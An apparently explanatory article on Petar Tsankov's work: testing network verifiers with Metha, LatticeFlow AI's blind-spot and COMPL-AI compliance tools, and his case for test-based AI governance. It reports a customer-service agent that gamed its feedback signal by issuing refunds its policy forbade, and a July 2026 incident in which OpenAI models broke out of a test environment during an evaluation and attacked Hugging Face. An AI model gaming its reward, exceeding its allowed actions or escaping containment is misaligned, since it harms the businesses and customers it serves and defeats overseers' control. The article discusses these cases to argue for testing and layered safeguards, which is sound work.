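A proof about a computer network depends on a model of how routers behave, and real routers have many quirks. If the model is wrong, the proof may be wrong too, as happened when Securify's rules failed to capture Ethereum's behaviour. In *Metha*, Birkner, Brodmann and colleagues (2021) looked for such errors in other people's verifiers. Tsankov was the third of five authors.

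One error they found involves a network in which no other zone may reach zone 51, which holds the critical equipment. The engineers forgot to block traffic to zone 51 at zone 10's router, but left an old instruction there to announce a large range of addresses as a single block. Batfish, a widely known verifier, incorrectly modeled this instruction as making the router discard traffic to those addresses, so it reported that zone 51 was isolated when zone 10 could reach it.

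Metha finds errors like this by generating configurations and running each one twice, once in the verifier and once on a virtual network of real Cisco or Juniper router software. Any difference between the resulting routing tables, which list where each router sends traffic, points to an error. To limit the number of configurations, Metha tries only the lowest, the highest and one ordinary value of each numerical setting. Even so, a single OSPF instruction can have 25 variants on each router, so Metha uses tests that cover every pair of settings rather than every combination. When it finds a difference, it removes instructions and repeats the test until it has the smallest set that still causes the error. This took 14.1 extra tests on average.

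In 1,794 tests of Batfish on a network of four routers, Metha found 20 bugs. The same number of random configurations, which followed the grammar but often made no sense as a network, found three. Most of the improvement came from making the configurations meaningful, since random ones that met this condition found 16. In longer runs on three tools, the team found 62 bugs:

| Tool | Bugs that caused a crash | Silent bugs | Confirmed by developers |
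|---|---|---|---|
| Batfish | 5 | 24 | 29 |
| NV | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| C-BGP | 0 | 3 | not known |

The 52 silent bugs are the more dangerous kind because the user gets a wrong answer with no warning. The total may count some errors twice, since Metha cannot determine whether two faults have the same cause in the verifier's code. Metha is a testing tool, so it cannot show that a verifier has no bugs left. The team did not test NetDice with Metha.

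### The John Atanasoff Award

In 2018 Tsankov received the John Atanasoff Award from Rumen Radev, the President of Bulgaria. The award is named after a computer pioneer of Bulgarian descent and has gone to young Bulgarian computing researchers since 2003, according to the President of the Republic of Bulgaria's *John Atanasoff Award* page. Bulgarian National Radio's *President Rumen Radev* described the winning work as new methods for automatically protecting modern software systems, including computer networks, smart contracts, and programs that process personal data. The broadcaster mistakenly called Tsankov a doctoral student; he was a postdoctoral researcher, as the education newspaper Az-buki (2018) reported.

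Neither outlet mentioned neural networks when describing the work, so the award seems to have been for Tsankov's research as a whole rather than for AI2. But Az-buki quoted him as saying that the aim was to guarantee that artificial intelligence does what people have set it to do.

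## LatticeFlow AI and the case for evidence in AI governance

In 2020 Tsankov founded LatticeFlow with three colleagues from ETH Zurich: Pavol Bielik, now the chief technology officer, and the professors Martin Vechev and Andreas Krause. The company later added "AI" to its name. Tsankov is still chief executive and sits on the board, according to LatticeFlow AI's *Driven by People. Grounded in Science. Powered by Swiss Precision*.

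LatticeFlow raised $2.8 million in a seed round, according to INSAIT's *LatticeFlow*, and $12 million in a Series A round in October 2022. Atlantic Bridge and OpenOcean led the Series A, which brought the total to $14.8 million, as LatticeFlow announced. There seems to have been no venture round since, as Tech.eu's funding tracker page, *LatticeFlow*, lists only these two. ZoomInfo's *How Much Did LatticeFlow Raise?* gives a total of $17.8 million and an undated "recent" $3 million. The extra money might be a public grant, since LatticeFlow AI lists funding from the Swiss Innovation Agency among its news, or ZoomInfo may have counted the seed round twice.

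### Finding where a vision model fails

An image-recognition model can do well on average and still fail on one kind of picture. Suppose a model that inspects cars for damage correctly classifies 97% of 10,000 test photos. Of its 300 errors, 150 could fall among 200 photos that show an undamaged car with somebody's hand in view, so the model would get three-quarters of that group wrong despite its high average. LatticeFlow called such weaknesses blind spots. Its first product searched for them automatically and also looked for faults in the data, such as wrong labels and poor-quality images.

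The hand comes from a real case. People who photograph a damaged car often point at the scratch, and LatticeFlow found that models trained on such photos learned to treat fingers as a sign of damage. The remedy was to remove the fingers from all the images. AIN.UA's *Bulgarian-founded deeptech startup LatticeFlow raises $12M in a Series A round* (2022) reported that the company had more than ten customers in Europe and the US by November 2022. They included Siemens and the US Army, according to INSAIT.

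This product tested models without proving anything about them. An AI2 proof covers every image in an exactly described set, including images nobody has taken, but nobody can exactly describe the set of all photos with a finger in them. By giving up that guarantee, LatticeFlow could look for the failures that customers actually had. Its search for blind spots covers only the customer's images, so it misses any weakness that none of them reveals.

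### COMPL-AI: from a law to a score

The company turned to governance with the EU AI Act, which the European Parliament passed in March 2024. The Act sets broad duties, such as "appropriate" explainability, without specifying how to measure them. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) translated these duties into technical requirements for large language models and assembled tests for them. The team came from ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI. Tsankov was the eleventh of twelve authors and not among the six marked as lead authors.

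One part of the framework works like this:

1. The Act's principle of transparency includes making people aware when they are dealing with an AI system.
2. Article 50(1) turns this into a duty. Providers must design any system that interacts directly with people so that those people know it is an AI.
3. The team derived a technical requirement for the model, "Disclosure of AI Presence".
4. To test it, they wrote 74 scenarios with yes-or-no questions, some straightforward and some misleading. The right answer is always that the model is not human.
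5. The score is the share of right answers. Claude 3 Opus scored 1.00, GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.59 and Yi-34B 0.36, or about 27 of the 74.

The suite then averages the scores, which hides much of the detail. Yi-34B's transparency score of 0.46 is the average of 0.62 for capabilities, 0.85 for interpretability, 0.36 for disclosure and 0 for traceability. Averaging that with the scores for the other principles gives 0.75 overall. Llama 2-70B had the same overall score, although it gave the right answer in 89% of the disclosure scenarios. Guldimann and colleagues chose simple averages because the Act does not rank its requirements. However, a provider cannot make up for breaching one duty by doing well on the rest, so the scores for individual requirements are more useful than the total.

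None of the 12 models they tested fully met the Act's requirements. Overall scores ran from 0.72 to 0.84, with GPT-4 Turbo scoring highest. Nearly all the models were weak on fairness, with scores between 0.37 and 0.63, and the smaller models were easy to confuse or attack. General ability did not guarantee good scores in other areas. Mixtral-8x7B scored 0.68 for capabilities but 0.32 for resistance to attacks such as hidden instructions in its input. The providers had also published too little about their training data to satisfy the Act's reporting duties.

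Some of the high scores mean little. Every model got 1.00 for protecting personal data, because the team did not have the training data and had to guess which people's details a model might have memorised. There was no adequate test for explainability. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only a few tests for each requirement, and that nobody can turn a score into a verdict on compliance until official standards exist. The paper includes a notice that COMPL-AI is "not an official auditing software".

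The models in the paper are now several generations old, but the suite is open source and works on newer ones. The company has since run it on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and announced "critical compliance gaps" in the headline, a firmer conclusion than the paper's limitations justify.

### From one law to forty frameworks

LatticeFlow AI then built a business on the same method of turning rules into tests. In May 2025 it launched AI Insights, which gives companies reports on the security and fairness of a language model before they adopt it. In *LatticeFlow Launches AI Insights*, the company criticised public leaderboards because developers can tune a model to score well on them.

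A company also has to know which AI systems it runs before it can test them. In January 2026 LatticeFlow AI (2026) bought AI Sonar, a Dublin business whose software finds AI systems across a company's computers, including "shadow AI" that staff use without approval. Tsankov then described AI governance as "a technical discipline, much like cybersecurity". In March LatticeFlow AI announced a partnership with SAP, the business software maker, and put its platform on the SAP Store, according to TechIntelPro's *LatticeFlow AI Partners with SAP to Enable Enterprise AI Risk Control* (2026). The listing is not an endorsement, since SAP leaves the accuracy of the information on the store page, *Measure and manage AI risk across the entire AI lifecycle*, to the publisher.

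AI Atlas, a public registry, extends COMPL-AI's approach to other laws and standards. It links each written rule to technical controls, which are tests or mechanisms that check or enforce the rule on a running system. The registry covered more than 20 frameworks in June 2026 and more than 40 by July 15, when LatticeFlow AI (2026) combined it with the discovery and testing tools in a single platform. On its homepage, *Control AI Risk in the Agentic World*, the company now reports more than 400 controls and more than 100 ready-made evaluations. One evaluation can serve several controls, but the difference in numbers suggests some controls still have no ready-made test.

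In September the company added the AI Risk Center, a service in which its experts help run the platform for customers. The same month LatticeFlow published a benchmark for political bias in language models, and in October it reported results for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model.

In its releases, LatticeFlow AI calls AI Insights the first independent service of its kind, AI Atlas the world's first public registry of its kind, and the AI Risk Center the first managed service for AI governance. No outside source reporting on the company confirms these claims.

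Gartner, a research firm that rates technology suppliers, probably mentioned LatticeFlow AI in its first Magic Quadrant report on AI governance platforms without placing it in the quadrant. Magic Quadrant reports normally sort suppliers into leaders, challengers, visionaries and niche players, and a supplier with a place would normally advertise which one. In June 2026 LatticeFlow AI (2026) announced its "recognition" in the report but named no category, and its download page, *Download the Gartner® Magic Quadrant™ shaping AI governance decisions*, has the words "mentioned in". In July the company went further and wrote that the report recognised it as "the pioneering vendor" in evidence-based governance. Gartner states in its standard disclaimer that it endorses no supplier.

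### Policies without controls

Tsankov explained the thinking behind these products in an October 2026 article for the Swiss IT magazine Netzwoche, *KI-Sicherheit und Governance brauchen Beweise statt Glauben*. The title means roughly "AI security and governance need evidence, not faith". *Beweise* can mean proofs or evidence, and Tsankov describes evidence from tests.

Tsankov argues that software engineers were scanning programs for weaknesses and hiring people to break into them long before any policy required it. With AI, he says, the policies came first. Nearly every company now has one, but few can demonstrate that their systems follow it. Regulators increasingly want such evidence, and he cites the EU AI Act and guidance from Finma, the Swiss financial regulator.

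Tsankov sees companies relying on hope in three places. Staff tick off risks by hand in a spreadsheet, which produces documents but no evidence. Engineers install filters to block attacks but never attack the filters to test whether they work. Managers replace one model with a cheaper one without checking that it still meets the same requirements.

His main example is a customer-service agent, an AI system that can take actions as well as answer questions. According to a CNBC report he cites, the agent learned that customers who got refunds left good feedback, and began approving refunds that its policy did not allow. The company knew of the risk and had a rule against such refunds, but nobody checked whether the agent followed it.

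Tsankov explains what the company should have done. He starts with a general risk from a published framework, here an agent that pursues a goal beyond its task. The company's policy turns this into a rule that refunds are allowed only under certain conditions. The tester then derives inputs from the policy, each of which tests one rule or limit. In one input, a customer offers good feedback in return for a refund. In others, the customer applies pressure, rephrases the request or switches to French. Every input goes through the whole application, including its filters, and the tester checks what the agent does as well as what it says, because it could politely refuse a refund and still issue it.

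The first round would have revealed improper refunds. For the repair, Tsankov wants several layers of protection, tested together, and he warns companies never to rely on an agent to stay within its limits. In the refund case, one layer could be a few lines of ordinary code between the agent and the payment system that check each refund against the order record and refuse any that break the rule. The tester would then rerun the same inputs.

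Tsankov draws the same lesson from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He thinks each safeguard made sense by itself, but together they failed. If so, checking each safeguard separately would not have been enough.

The attack is also a problem for anyone who relies on evaluations, because it began during one. Testers have to contain a capable agent while they evaluate it.

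In a 2022 interview with The Recursive, an online magazine, Tsankov wanted rules against extreme uses of AI such as mass surveillance and social scoring. For everything else that brings a benefit, he said, "we should try to not be too much in the way". In 2026 he still opposes slowing AI down, but his main concern has changed. In 2022 it was that models did not work well enough for companies to use. He now presents evidence of control as something that companies need and regulators expect.

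### How far the evidence goes

Tests only sample what a system does. Suppose a tester sends the refund agent 300 randomly chosen requests and sees no improper refund. If the agent failed on 1% of requests, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The tester can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%, but a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 10,000 improper refunds in a million requests. The calculation also assumes that real customers behave like the random sample, and a fraudster will look for wording that nobody tried. Deliberately difficult inputs, such as those Tsankov recommends, usually find faults faster, but testers cannot use them to estimate the failure rate in this way.

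LatticeFlow AI's July release includes a reply from Apostol Vassilev, an AI security expert at the US standards institute NIST. He argues that organisations have to keep measuring and constraining an AI system while it runs, because nobody can build "a flawless, permanent wall" around it. This is sensible, especially as models and attacks keep changing, but monitoring often catches a failure only after it has happened.

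Tsankov's advice not to trust the agent suggests a better approach, which is to pass every refund through a short piece of ordinary code. Engineers can then prove that the code enforces the rule, whatever the agent does. This works only for rules that a programmer can state exactly, such as "within 30 days of purchase". For duties such as treating customers fairly, tests are the best evidence available.

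A good test score also does not establish legal compliance. The duty in Article 50(1) falls on the provider of the whole system, while COMPL-AI tests only the model. A company that used Yi-34B could probably meet the duty with a clear notice above the chat window, despite the model's score of 0.36. A model with a perfect score might never mention that it is an AI unless somebody asks. Even following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models is not conclusive evidence of compliance, as Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025) explains.

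The company has been less careful in its marketing than in its research. An October 2025 release on Business Wire promised that LatticeFlow AI and its partner Vanta would give companies a clear path to "prove compliance with the EU AI Act". Tests can supply part of the evidence a regulator asks for, but the COMPL-AI paper explicitly declines to treat them as proof of compliance.

Finally, Tsankov has a commercial interest in what he recommends, because his company's platform is meant to solve the problems raised in the article, namely spreadsheets, untested filters and unchecked model changes. That does not make the argument wrong, and neither the refund case nor the Hugging Face attack depends on his word. But it is a reason to prefer tests that outsiders can repeat. Anyone can rerun COMPL-AI, because its code is public. A paid evaluation is harder to check unless the customer publishes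 it, and the company is less independent when a customer such as SAP is also a business partner.
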